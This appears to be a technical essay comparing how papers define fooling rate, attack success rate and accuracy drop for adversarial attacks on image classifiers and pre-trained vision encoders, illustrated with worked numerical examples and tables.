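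Suppose the 1,000 images in the example come from ten equally common classes, and a perturbation makes the classifier label every image "fox". Before the attack, the classifier recognised 70 of the 100 foxes and labelled 30 other animals "fox". The 100 images already labelled "fox" keep their label, so the fooling rate is 90%. Accuracy falls from 70% to 10%, a drop of 60 points. The fooling rate is 30 points higher than the drop, a difference of 300 images. Of these, 240 are images that change from another wrong label to "fox", which adds to the fooling rate but leaves accuracy unchanged. The other 60 come from the 30 foxes that the classifier had missed, which count twice because their new, correct labels add to the fooling rate and also reduce the accuracy drop.

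Once the attack makes the classifier give every image the same label, its answers contain no information about the image, even though accuracy drops by only 60 points while the fooling rate is 90%. Accuracy started at 70%, and the classifier is still right on the one class in ten that has that label, so a collapse onto a single label could not have lowered accuracy further.

If the classes are not equally common, the remaining accuracy depends on which label the classifier predicts most often after the attack. In OCTMNIST, healthy scans make up 47.2% of the validation images but only a quarter of the test images. If an attack made a classifier label every scan "normal", its accuracy would be 47.2% on the validation set and 25% on the test set. The attack would look much weaker on the validation set, although the classifier would be equally useless on both.

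The "dominant labels" that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed are a milder version of this. Their graph of label changes for GoogLeNet falls into separate clusters, and in each cluster most of the arrows lead to a single label. The algorithm doesn't choose these labels in advance. The researchers hypothesize that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many different images.

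The dominant labels help to narrow the bounds. GoogLeNet's fooling rate was 78.9%, and its public version has a clean accuracy of 65.8%. On these numbers alone, the accuracy drop could be anything from 10.5 to 65.8 points. A drop of 10.5 points would require every originally misclassified image to be classified correctly after the attack, which the dominant labels rule out for most of them. Each of the 1,000 classes has only 50 images in the ImageNet validation set, so ten dominant labels would be correct for at most 1% of the images. If such corrections are rare enough to ignore, at least 78.9 − 34.2 = 44.7% of the images must have gone from right to wrong, and the drop is between about 45 and 66 points. This is an estimate and not a strict bound, because the graph shows only the label that most images of each class received.

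### Attacks that skip misclassified images

Recoveries and wrong-to-wrong changes can only occur if the attack alters images that the classifier already gets wrong. The most common tests of defences leave those images unaltered.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers can run on any classifier without adjusting settings. They define adversarial examples only for images that the classifier gets right. AutoAttack first runs the classifier on the clean images and counts the misclassified ones as failures. It then runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images not yet counted as failures.

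The result is a/N, the share of images that are classified correctly both before and after the attack. Because c is zero, accuracy under attack exactly equals clean accuracy times (1 − attack success rate), the product rule from the previous section. If the attack also corrects some misclassified images, accuracy under attack exceeds this product by c/N, or 3 points in the example. Changes from one wrong label to another do not affect the rule.

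AutoAttack is also the standard test for RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench's public ranking lists robust accuracy next to clean accuracy (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), so readers can work out the attack success rate, although the ranking doesn't show it.

The attack success rate and the accuracy drop can rank networks differently. In Croce and Hein's results, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.1% to 44.0% accuracy, a drop of 43.1 points. A CIFAR-100 network fell from 53.8% to 19.0%, a drop of 34.9 points. The CIFAR-100 network lost fewer points, but it started with lower accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 64.8% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 49.5% for the CIFAR-10 network.

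A fooling rate computed from AutoAttack's output would always equal the accuracy drop, because AutoAttack leaves already misclassified images unaltered and their predicted labels stay the same. For the CIFAR-10 network, both would be 43.1% (last row of the table above). An attack that alters every image could have a much higher fooling rate on the same classifier without causing any more misclassifications.

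RobustBench uses a different rule in its separate ranking for common image corruptions such as noise and blur, where no attacker chooses which images to alter. Croce and colleagues apply each corruption to the test images and report the average accuracy on the results. An image therefore counts as correct if the classifier labels the corrupted version correctly, even if it mislabeled the clean one.

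Universal perturbations resemble corruptions in this respect, since the same change is applied to every image. Transferred perturbations are often similar, because the attacker works on a surrogate network that makes some different mistakes from the victim network, and so doesn't know which images the victim misclassifies. A researcher with the true labels can still exclude the victim's mistakes when calculating a success rate. But if the reported accuracy is the share of altered images that the victim classifies correctly, it includes recoveries, and the product rule gives a value that is too low.

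### When a published fooling rate is smaller than the drop

The fooling rate can't be smaller than the accuracy drop when both are measured on the same images with the same perturbations, using one predicted label per image before the attack and one after. If a paper reports a smaller fooling rate, the two numbers must have been measured or defined differently, or one of them is wrong.

The fooling rate and the accuracy drop may be measured on different images. Croce and Hein note that some of the papers whose results they checked used only part of the test set, and they used 1,000 ImageNet images instead of all 50,000. The choice of images matters most if it depends on the classifier's answers. The attack in the middle row of the table has a fooling rate of 51% over all 1,000 images. If the researcher measures accuracy only on the 700 images that were initially correct, accuracy falls from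 100% to 40%, and this drop of 60 points is larger than the fooling rate.

The fooling rate and the accuracy drop may also be measured with different perturbations. For one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 80.9%, one of AutoAttack's four attacks left 57.1% of the images correctly classified, and all four together left 43.5%. If the single attack were applied only to initially correct images, its fooling rate would be about 24% of all images, compared with an accuracy drop of 37 points under all four attacks.

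Alternatively, the "drop" may be relative. In the middle row of the table, accuracy falls by 41 points from 70%, a relative drop of 58.6%. This is more than the fooling rate of 51%, although the absolute drop is less.

The name "fooling rate" may also refer to a conditional measure. Counting only initially correct images can't by itself make the rate smaller than the accuracy drop, because b/(a + b) is always at least as large as (b − c)/N. The rate can fall below the accuracy drop if an image has to receive one particular label to count as fooled, because many images that lose their correct label then no longer count. A rate that covers only initially misclassified images can also be smaller than the accuracy drop. For the attack in the middle row, it would be 30%, compared with an accuracy drop of 41 points.

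Finally, some classifiers are randomised and may return different labels for the same image on different runs. RobustBench excludes them partly for this reason. Croce and Hein tested several and averaged the results over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.85 points. If the fooling rate and the accuracy drop come from different runs, variation this small could make the drop exceed the fooling rate only when the two are almost equal. Larger discrepancies arise if a researcher averages accuracy over the runs but compares majority labels to decide whether the label has changed. Suppose a classifier labels a dog correctly in every run before the attack and in 60% of runs afterwards. Its average accuracy on this image falls by 40 points, but the fooling rate for the image is zero because the majority label is still "dog".

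## Do papers mean the same thing by these names?

Papers use these names differently, and even a single definition can be read in several ways. Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered input that stays within the budget and that the classifier gets wrong. In the footnote mentioned earlier, they give two other rules. One also requires the classifier to be right on the original image, and the other requires only that its answer change. On the 1,000 images of the running example, the attack succeeds on 690 under the main definition (b + d + e), 420 under the

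first alternative (b) and 630 under the second (b + c + e).

None of these rules fixes the denominator. The names that researchers give to the resulting percentages don't reliably reveal either choice.

### Attack success rate

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) sets three conditions for an adversarial example. The classifier must label the original image correctly, label the altered image incorrectly, and give the two images different labels. The third condition follows from the first two. In the example, only the 420 images classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it qualify.

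Adam and colleagues were testing a defence that inserts autoencoders, networks that compress a signal and rebuild it, between the layers of a classifier to remove the attacker's changes. Such a defence can also reduce accuracy on unattacked images, and they didn't want to count that loss as attack success. On handwritten digits, the full defence lowered the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 17.6% to 14.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 95.7%. If the success rates are shares of the initially correct digits, and the initially misread ones stayed wrong, the total error rate under attack barely fell, from 18.4% to 18.2%.

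The three conditions determine which images count as successes, but they serve their purpose only if the denominator also excludes the initially wrong images. Suppose a useless defence makes the classifier wrong on another 200 clean images in the example, and the attack still succeeds on 60% of the 500 that remain correct. Successes fall from 42% to 30% of all images, so the defence seems to work, but they stay at 60% of the initially correct images.

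Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the denominator explicitly. They define attack success rate as the share of initially correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, which is 60% in the example. They do so for much the same reason, to separate the effect of the attack from errors that the classifier makes anyway.

*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021) uses "attack success rate" differently. It studies black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign, and defines the untargeted attack success rate as the probability that the classifier gives an attacked sign any label except the true one. This rate covers all attacked signs, including those the classifier misreads without stickers, so it is the error under attack, 69% in the example. The paper defines clean accuracy separately,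 so a reader who has both figures can work out the accuracy drop.

They also define a targeted attack success rate, the probability that the classifier gives an attacked sign the label that the attacker chose. This rate can't be calculated from the five outcome counts, because they don't record which wrong label an image received. It also doesn't depend on the clean prediction. If the attacker wants "fox", a dog that the classifier labels "fox" both before and after the attack counts as a success.

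In work on universal perturbations, "success rate" can mean the fooling rate. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) look for perturbations that still work after rotation, rescaling or a change in contrast, as a sticker on a camera might need to. Their "universal adversarial success rate" is the probability that the perturbation changes the classifier's label. This probability is 63% in the example.

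Xu and Singh then define a second rate, the "robust universal adversarial success rate", as the probability that a randomly transformed copy of the perturbation still has a universal success rate above some threshold. This is a share of perturbations, not of images. With a threshold of 60%, a perturbation has a robust success rate of 80% if four in five of its transformed copies pass, even if each of those copies changes only 61% of the labels. To estimate the rate to within ψ with probability at least 1 − φ, they need n ≥ ln(2/φ)/(2ψ²) random copies. They set both ψ and φ to 0.05, which gives 738 copies. The formula doesn't include the number of test images, so the guarantee covers only the choice of transformation, not the choice of images.

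### Fooling rate

The name "fooling rate" has at least three meanings. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) uses the original one, the share of images whose label changes. In the example, this is 63% of all 1,000 images.

*SAIPAS* describes an attack that places metal reflectors around a vehicle so that a classifier misreads its radar image. The paper defines fooling rate as the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, which is 60% in the example. It cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the name, although their paper doesn't require the classifier to be right about the original image. It also treats "attack success rate" as a synonym and traces the measure to the "error rate" of Goodfellow and colleagues, which counts all wrong answers on altered images and is 69% in the example.

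For the radar images, this confusion hardly matters. Let A be the clean accuracy, S the attack success rate, F the fooling rate in the original sense, and W the share of initially wrong images whose label changes. The weighted average from the previous section can be rearranged as

F − S = (1 − A) × (W − S)

W and S both lie between 0 and 1, so the fooling rate in the original sense, F, and the success rate, S, can't differ by more than the clean error rate, 1 − A. The main classifier in the radar experiments correctly classifies 99.6% of its test images. If the published 69.1% were a simple share of the initially correct images, F would be between 68.8% and 69.2%. In the example, where clean accuracy is 70% and the success rate is 60%, F could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

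The researchers compute a separate arrangement of reflectors for each vehicle class, measure the fooling rate on that class, and average the rates to get 69.1%. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one. Suppose the 700 images in the example that the classifier initially got right were 600 dogs and 100 foxes, and the attack fooled it on 390 of the dogs and 30 of the foxes. The fooling rate over all 700 images would still be 60%, but the average of the two class rates, 65% and 30%, would be 47.5%.

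Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, call the accuracy drop a fooling rate. They attack networks that recognise three-dimensional objects from pictures taken from twelve sides. To calculate the fooling rate, they average accuracy over repeated runs and subtract the average after the attack from the average before it. For a network given only the front view of each object, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy from 92.75% to 25.49%, which they report as a fooling rate of 67.26%. The relative accuracy drop would be 72.5%. Their formula gives 39 in the example, compared with 63 for the original fooling rate.

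When fooling rate means the drop in accuracy, a low value doesn't prove that few labels changed. In one experiment, Sun and Sun computed perturbations on single-view networks and used them on a network that combines all twelve views. Altering just one view produced a fooling rate of at most 0.41%, and they conclude that such an attack fails. It didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but the network had misclassified about 5.5% of the objects before the attack, and recoveries among these could have offset new errors. By the bounds in the previous section, up to 0.41 + 2 × 5.5 = 11.4% of the labels could have changed. That many changes are unlikely, but the accuracy drop alone can't rule them out.

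Even the accuracy drop depends on how researchers treat failed attacks. Another of Sun and Sun's methods attacks the multi-view network directly and restores the original image whenever the attack fails. A misclassified image that the attack happens to correct therefore still counts as wrong. In the example, this rule would remove the 30 recoveries, lower accuracy under attack from 31% to 28%, and raise the "fooling rate" from 39 to 42 points.

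### Limits on queries and distance

Papers that use the same reference label and denominator can still define success differently. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks. In many of them, the attacker queries the classifier with an altered picture and uses the answer to adjust the picture. Some papers limit the number of queries, some limit the size of the perturbation, and some limit neither.

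Mahmood and colleagues describe each paper's rule with a "threat vector" of three entries, [w_c, w_q, w_ε]. An entry is 1 if success requires the condition and 0 if it doesn't:

- w_c: the classifier must give a wrong label;
- w_q: the attack must stay within a fixed number of queries;
- w_ε: the altered image must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

The success rate is then the share of initially correct images that meet all the required conditions. Suppose the 420 successes in the example come from an attack without limits, 350 of them stay within a distance limit, and 280 of those also stay within a query limit. The success rate is 60% under [1, 0, 0], 50% under [1, 0, 1] and 40% under [1, 1, 1], although the attack and the classifier are the same each time.

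The 20 papers use five vectors. Nine require a wrong label and a distance limit but no query limit, six require only a wrong label, and two require all three conditions. Mahmood and colleagues set w_c to 0 for two attacks, qFool and GeoDA, because those papers report the typical size of the perturbation instead of how often the label becomes wrong. With w_c at 0, the formula no longer measures misclassification and would count an unaltered image as a success.

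Mahmood and colleagues compare two attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The Square attack changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help. ZO-ADMM uses the classifier's answers to its queries to estimate how to alter the image. The reported success rates are 92.2% for Square and 100% for ZO-ADMM, but they can't show which attack is better because the two attacks had different criteria for success. Square, with the vector [1, 0, 1], had to find a wrong label within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original image, while ZO-ADMM, with [1, 0, 0], only had to find a wrong label.

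Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced ZO-ADMM in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*. They limit the change to any pixel value, but write that the attacker needs to raise this limit if it is too small for the attack to succeed. A separate term in their formula keeps the overall perturbation small. ZO-ADMM's near-perfect success rate is unsurprising, because the limit can be raised until the label changes. The size of the perturbation and the number of queries are more informative.

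Some details of the comparison are inaccurate. The results table in *Back in Black* lists ZO-ADMM at 98%, not 100%. *Square Attack* (2019) reports a failure rate of 7.1% for this experiment, so the success rate is 92.9%. It also sets a limit of 10,000 queries per image, so Square's vector should be [1, 1, 1] under Mahmood and colleagues' rule. These corrections strengthen their argument, since Square faced one more restriction than they counted.

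Identical vectors don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Mahmood and colleagues also assign [1, 0, 1] to the P-RGF attack, and list its success rate on Inception v3 as 98.1%. P-RGF's Euclidean budget in that test was about 16.4, more than three times Square's budget of 5. The vector records that a budget exists but not its size or norm, so readers still have to look those up. Square failed on 7.1% of the images with the Euclidean budget of 5, but on only 0.3% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

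Averaging over only the successful attacks can also distort query counts. In the Euclidean test on Inception v3, Square averaged 1,100 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images, so its average left out difficult images that Square's included. On the images where Square, SimBA and a third attack all succeeded, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

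Some researchers fix the success rate in advance and measure how large a perturbation is needed to reach it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the smallest distortion needed for a 90% success rate. For a vegetable seed classifier built on the pre-trained encoder CLIP, the distortion needed at this success rate, measured as the mean squared change per pixel value, was about a tenth as large for pictures of 400 by 400 pixels as for pictures of 64 by 64.

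Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack can also affect the average smallest distance to an adversarial example, which Carlini and colleagues mention as a common measure of robustness. If these images are given a distance of zero, the 300 in the running example would make the average over all images 30% lower than the average over the initially correct ones.

### How large a change of label counts

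Mopuri and colleagues object instead that the fooling rate treats all changes of label alike. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, and confusing two breeds is usually less serious than failing to recognise a stop sign. They propose counting a change only if the old and new labels differ enough in meaning, with the threshold depending on the application. Under this rule, a change from "wolf" to "fox" might not count as fooling.

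They also propose a "fooling rate at rank K", which counts an attack as successful only if the original label is no longer among the classifier's K highest-scoring labels. With K = 1, this is the ordinary fooling rate. With a larger K, the attack has to move at least K other labels above the original one.

Attacks with similar ordinary fooling rates can score very differently under this stricter rule. DeepFool has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it can change nearly any label. But in Mopuri and colleagues' tests on 10,000 images, it never pushed the original label below third place, and it almost always only swapped the top two labels. Its fooling rate at rank K is therefore zero from K = 3 upwards. Averaged over ranks up to 100, on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored between 0.28 and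 0.40, and a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

DeepFool is designed to find the smallest change to an image that alters its label, so its low score doesn't make it a poor attack. But the score shows that an attack can reach an ordinary fooling rate close to 100% while changing the ranking only very slightly.

### Testing only on correctly classified images

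Most of the disagreement about reference labels and denominators disappears if researchers test only on images that the classifier gets right. Clean accuracy is then 100% by construction, and the fooling rate, attack success rate and error under attack are equal. In the example, the attack causes the classifier to misclassify 420 of the 700 remaining images, so all three measures are 60%, and accuracy drops by 60 points instead of 39.

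Mopuri and colleagues calculate fooling rate with the same formula as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but on different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Mopuri and colleagues use 10,000 validation images that are correctly classified before the attack. The fooling rate can therefore be 63% under one protocol and 60% under the other. The gap is limited in general only by the clean error rate, so it can be much larger for a classifier with low clean accuracy.

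Testing an attack only on images the classifier already labels correctly is sensible for studying how easily the attack makes correct answers wrong, but it hides how often the classifier was right before the attack. Classifiers with clean accuracies of 95% and 50% both start at 100% on the selected images. If the attack succeeds on 60% of those images, it makes correct answers wrong on 57% of the full test set for the first classifier and 30% for the second. Readers need the original clean accuracy to calculate these figures.

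When researchers compare several classifiers, they also have to decide whose correct answers determine the test images. If they select images separately for each classifier, the classifiers are tested on different images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* normally avoids this by keeping only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. This selection probably favours easy images. An image that one model misclassifies may well be one that the others only narrowly get right, which makes it easier to attack, so leaving such images out is likely to lower the success rate for every model.

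The same question arises with transfer attacks, because the surrogate and the victim make different mistakes. In the radar experiments, the attacked network must classify the original image correctly, even when the researchers computed the perturbation on another network. Selecting images that the surrogate classifies correctly would not ensure this. If the surrogate classifies 700 images correctly and the victim misclassifies 100 of them, the victim's clean accuracy on those 700 is 85.7%, and its fooling rate, attack success rate and accuracy drop can again differ.

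### The definitions applied to the example

The values below use the same five outcome counts throughout, with no limit on queries or distance beyond those the attack already met.

| Source | Name used | Reference answer | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | attack success rate | true label | initially correct images | 60% |
| Adam and colleagues | attack success rate | true label | initially correct images (implied by their reason) | 60% |
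| Mahmood and colleagues | attack success rate | true label, if w_c = 1 | initially correct images | 60% |
| Zhao and Stamm | untargeted attack success rate | true label | all attacked images | 69% |
| Xu and Singh | universal adversarial success rate | clean prediction | all images | 63% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | fooling rate | clean prediction | all images | 63% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | fooling rate | clean prediction | selected images, all initially correct | 60% |
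| *SAIPAS* | fooling rate | true label | initially correct images, before averaging over classes | 60% |
| Sun and Sun | fooling rate | true label, before and after the attack | all images | 39 points |

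## What do the numbers show when a pre-trained encoder is tested on downstream tasks?

An attack on a pre-trained encoder affects several classifiers at once. Each has its own labels, clean accuracy and number of classes, so the same attack can produce very different percentages on each task.

In these experiments, the attacker first uses a public encoder and some images of their own, called the surrogate dataset, to compute a perturbation that changes the features of those images. This step uses no downstream labels. The researchers then train a classifier on the encoder's feature vectors for each downstream task, as an ordinary user would. Finally, they run each classifier on its test images with and without the perturbation.

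Most of the encoders in this section come from solo-learn, a public software library, and share one architecture, ResNet18. They differ in the method they used to learn from unlabelled images (such as BYOL, SimCLR or DINO) and in whether those images came from CIFAR10 or ImageNet. The usual downstream tasks are CIFAR10 and STL10 (ten classes each), ANIMALS10 (ten kinds of animal), SVHN (digits from house numbers), GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and ImageNet20 (a small selection from ImageNet).

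### From moved features to changed labels

A large shift in an image's features doesn't always change its predicted label. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the attack AdvEncoder in 2023, describe two ways such a shift can fail. The features may move a long way but stay among those of the same class. Or they may leave that class as the encoder originally separated it, but the downstream classifier draws its boundaries elsewhere and still classifies the image correctly. AdvEncoder is therefore designed to push the features of altered images far from those of all normal images, where they cluster together. A classifier is then likely to give most of the altered images the same label.

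Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how feature shifts caused by ordinary image edits relate to accuracy. They tested six encoders from the CLIP and DINO v2 families on images altered by nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression, blur and fog. They edited each image at several strengths and looked for the two resulting feature vectors with the largest angle between them. If s is the cosine of that angle, their measure is (1 − s)/2, which is 0 when the edits leave the features unchanged. The measure needs no labels, yet average classification accuracy on the edited images was roughly a linear function of it.

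Feature shift is therefore a useful predictor of a classifier's accuracy, but only after someone has used labelled images to fit the line relating the two for that classifier. That relationship also needn't hold for attacks, because an attacker, unlike a blur filter, chooses the direction of the shift.

### Two tasks with the same fooling rate

Suppose an attacker adds the same universal perturbation to the test images of two downstream tasks, A and B, with 1,000 images each. The classifier for A classifies 940 of its clean images correctly, and the classifier for B classifies 550 correctly.

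| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right (a) | 190 | 110 |
| Right, then wrong (b) | 750 | 440 |
| Wrong, then right (c) | 10 | 40 |
| Same wrong label (d) | 10 | 90 |
| New wrong label (e) | 40 | 320 |
| Fooling rate | 80% | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 79.8% | 80% |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 55% |
| Accuracy under attack | 20% | 15% |
| Accuracy drop | 74 points | 40 points |

The fooling rate and the attack success rate are practically the same for both tasks, but accuracy falls almost twice as far in A. With A for clean accuracy and S for the attack success rate, the drop is

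accuracy drop = A × S − c/N

The drop in accuracy is 0.94 × 79.8% − 1%, or 74 points, for task A and 0.55 × 80% − 4%, or 40 points, for task B. The attack makes about four in five correct answers wrong in both tasks, but task B has far fewer correct answers before the attack.

The fooling rate doesn't reflect this difference because the label-blind perturbation changes the labels of about 80% of both correctly and incorrectly classified images. Of the 800 changed labels, 50 were wrong to begin with in A and 360 in B, so the gap between the fooling rate and the accuracy drop, (2c + e)/N, is 6 points in A and 40 in B.

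The smaller drop doesn't mean that B withstood the attack better. Its classifier ends up with 15% accuracy, compared with 20% for A.

### Clean accuracy and the number of classes

Clean accuracy often varies widely between downstream tasks. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) list the clean accuracy of downstream classifiers built on ten encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. The classifiers correctly label 90.2% to 95.0% of the test images on CIFAR10 itself, but only 51.5% to 60.6% on ImageNet20. An attack therefore can't lower accuracy on ImageNet20 by more than 60.6 points, while its fooling rate can reach 100% on either task.

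The number of classes, C, also affects accuracy and fooling rate. When an attack causes the classifier to give every image the same label, as described earlier, accuracy is 1/C if the classes are equally common. The fooling rate is 1 − 1/C if the classifier used each label equally often before the attack. The table shows these values for the BYOL encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10. The clean accuracies are measured, with the first two taken from the 2024 paper and the third from the AdvEncoder paper. The other values are calculated from the assumptions above.

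| Downstream task | Classes | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate after collapse | Accuracy drop after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 94.5% | 90% | 84.5 points |
| ImageNet20 | 20 | 60.6% | 95% | 55.6 points |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 | 52.9% | 99% | 51.9 points |

All three classifiers have become useless, but the two measures rank the tasks in opposite orders. From top to bottom, the fooling rate rises from 90% to 99% while the drop shrinks from 84.5 to 51.9 points. Subtracting one from the other gives

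(1 − 1/C) − (A − 1/C) = 1 − A

so after a complete collapse of this kind, the gap equals the clean error rate, whatever the number of classes.

Most real attacks do not make accuracy collapse completely. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports accuracy on six tasks with and without AdvEncoder's perturbations, before applying its defence. The following averages cover eleven encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

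| Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.3% | 22.4% | 70.9 points | 76.0% |
| GTSRB | 79.2% | 17.2% | 62.0 points | 78.3% |
| SVHN | 66.4% | 13.1% | 53.3 points | 80.3% |
| ANIMALS10 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 34.3 points | 38.7% |
| STL10 | 82.6% | 52.0% | 30.6 points | 37.0% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1% | 33.2% | 29.9 points | 47.5% |

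Accuracy falls 17.6 points more on CIFAR10 than on SVHN, entirely because clean accuracy is higher on CIFAR10. As a share of clean accuracy, the loss is slightly larger on SVHN. Accuracy falls by almost the same number of points on STL10 and ImageNet20, but the STL10 classifiers started with higher clean accuracy and kept a larger share of it.

The drops in this table don't depend only on clean accuracy. ANIMALS10 has the second-highest clean accuracy and one of the smaller drops, so the attack must have worked less well there. The attacker's surrogate images came from CIFAR10, and Zhou and colleagues found that AdvEncoder works better when these images resemble the downstream ones. That may help explain the large drop on CIFAR10, but it hardly explains the ones on traffic signs and house numbers.

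An encoder's clean accuracy on a task depends on the classifier that researchers train on top of it. For SVHN, the 2026 defence paper reports between 57.9% and 73.3% with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10, and the 2024 paper reports between 90.3% and 95.1%. Different classifiers could explain part of this gap. But the 2024 paper's SVHN values are all within 0.8 points of its CIFAR10 values for the same encoder, which suggests that the SVHN row may contain CIFAR10 results by mistake. A reader who uses a clean accuracy from another paper to interpret a fooling rate could be off by 30 points.

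### What AdvEncoder's success rate counts

Later papers still use AdvEncoder as a standard test, so the meaning of its reported success rate matters. Zhou and colleagues write that the perturbation should lead to misclassification, then formalise this goal as a changed prediction:

h(g(x + δ)) ≠ h(g(x))

where g is the encoder and h the downstream classifier. This is the same step from "misclassified" to "changed" that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took with universal perturbations.

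The paper names two measures, "malicious accuracy", which is the accuracy under attack, and ASR, which "indicates the attack success rate". The main results tables use ASR, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a formula for it. The appendix does list the clean accuracy of every downstream classifier, which is enough to rule out several possible formulas.

The attack success rate (ASR) can't be the drop in accuracy in percentage points, because it can be higher than the clean accuracy. For the BYOL encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, with CIFAR10 also used as the surrogate dataset, the ASR on a 100-class version of ImageNet is 87.69%, while the classifier's clean accuracy on that task is 52.94%.

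The ASR can't be the error rate under attack either. On STL10, an older attack called NAG had an ASR of 6.76% against a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. If that were the error rate, accuracy under attack would be 93.24%. The clean accuracy is 62.49%, so the attack would have had to correct most of the classifier's mistakes.

The relative accuracy drop is harder to rule out as the definition of ASR, but the patch results are evidence against it. AdvEncoder can also produce a universal patch, a square covering about 3% of the image. On the CIFAR10 task, patches against the ReSSL encoder pre-trained on ImageNet had an ASR of 92.01% with three different surrogate datasets and 92.00% with a fourth. Four separately computed patches would be unlikely to agree so closely unless each made the classifier give almost every image the same label. Each class makes up 10% of the CIFAR10 test set,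 so accuracy under attack would then be about 10%. With a clean accuracy of 72.22%, the relative drop would be 86.2%, not 92%.

The 92.01% could be a fooling rate, meaning that 7.99% of all images kept the same predicted label after the attack, or an attack success rate (ASR) restricted to initially correct images, meaning that 7.99% of those images kept it. The tables are consistent with both, and only the evaluation script in the released code could show which was used. The fooling rate is more likely, since it matches the stated goal and the 2024 paper, which shares several authors with this one, defines ASR that way.

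For the BYOL example, both readings of the 87.69% figure lead to a similar conclusion. If it is a fooling rate, at least 87.69 − 47.06 = 40.6% of the images went from right to wrong. If it is the success rate on initially correct images, 87.69% × 52.94% = 46.4% did. With 100 classes, few images should go from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by about 40 to 53 points in either case.

The 2026 defence paper can't be used to fill in the missing accuracies, even though it tests the same attack on the same kinds of encoder. For a BYOL encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 and tested on STL10, the AdvEncoder paper reports an ASR of 63.48%, while the defence paper reports accuracy falling from 83.08% to 46.85%, a drop of 36.23 points. If the ASR is a fooling rate, it exceeds that drop by 27.25 points. Only 16.92% of the images were misclassified before the attack, so the attack would have to correct more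 than 60% of them to produce this gap. If the ASR is instead a success rate on initially correct images, the attack would have to correct even more. The two papers must have used different perturbations or noticeably different classifiers.

### Two defences with all three numbers

Both defence papers define the attack success rate as the share of altered images whose prediction differs from the prediction for the clean image, which makes it the same measure as the fooling rate. They also report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so readers can calculate the gap between the two from either paper alone.

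Zhou and colleagues' 2024 defence, Gen-AF, retrains the encoder and the downstream classifier on attacked images. The encoder needs a much smaller learning rate than the classifier because large changes to its weights destroy what it learned in pre-training. To show this, the researchers tried several learning rates with a SimCLR encoder on STL10. Lei and colleagues' defence, ZePAD, combines two retrained encoders with a third trained only on unattacked images, and relies more on whichever is more confident. The team tested versions of ZePAD with a DINO encoder on ANIMALS10.

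| Version tested | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop | Fooling rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-AF, encoder learning rate too high | 24.51% | 22.05% | 2.46 points | 31.52% | 29.06 points |
| Gen-AF, classifier learning rate too low | 45.56% | 42.00% | 3.56 points | 22.99% | 19.43 points |
| Gen-AF, chosen learning rates | 77.84% | 75.92% | 1.92 points | 12.71% | 10.79 points |
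| No defence (ZePAD paper) | 85.01% | 35.46% | 49.55 points | 63.35% | 13.80 points |
| ZePAD without the third encoder | 84.51% | 72.47% | 12.04 points | 19.36% | 7.32 points |
| ZePAD, complete | 91.66% | 74.71% | 16.95 points | 21.99% | 5.04 points |

In the three Gen-AF rows, accuracy drops by at most 3.6 points, so the attack has little effect by this measure. But the fooling rate ranges from 12.71% to 31.52%, mostly because of the classifier's own mistakes. As the clean error rate falls from 75% to 54% to 22%, the gap between the fooling rate and the accuracy drop shrinks from 29 points to 19 to 11.

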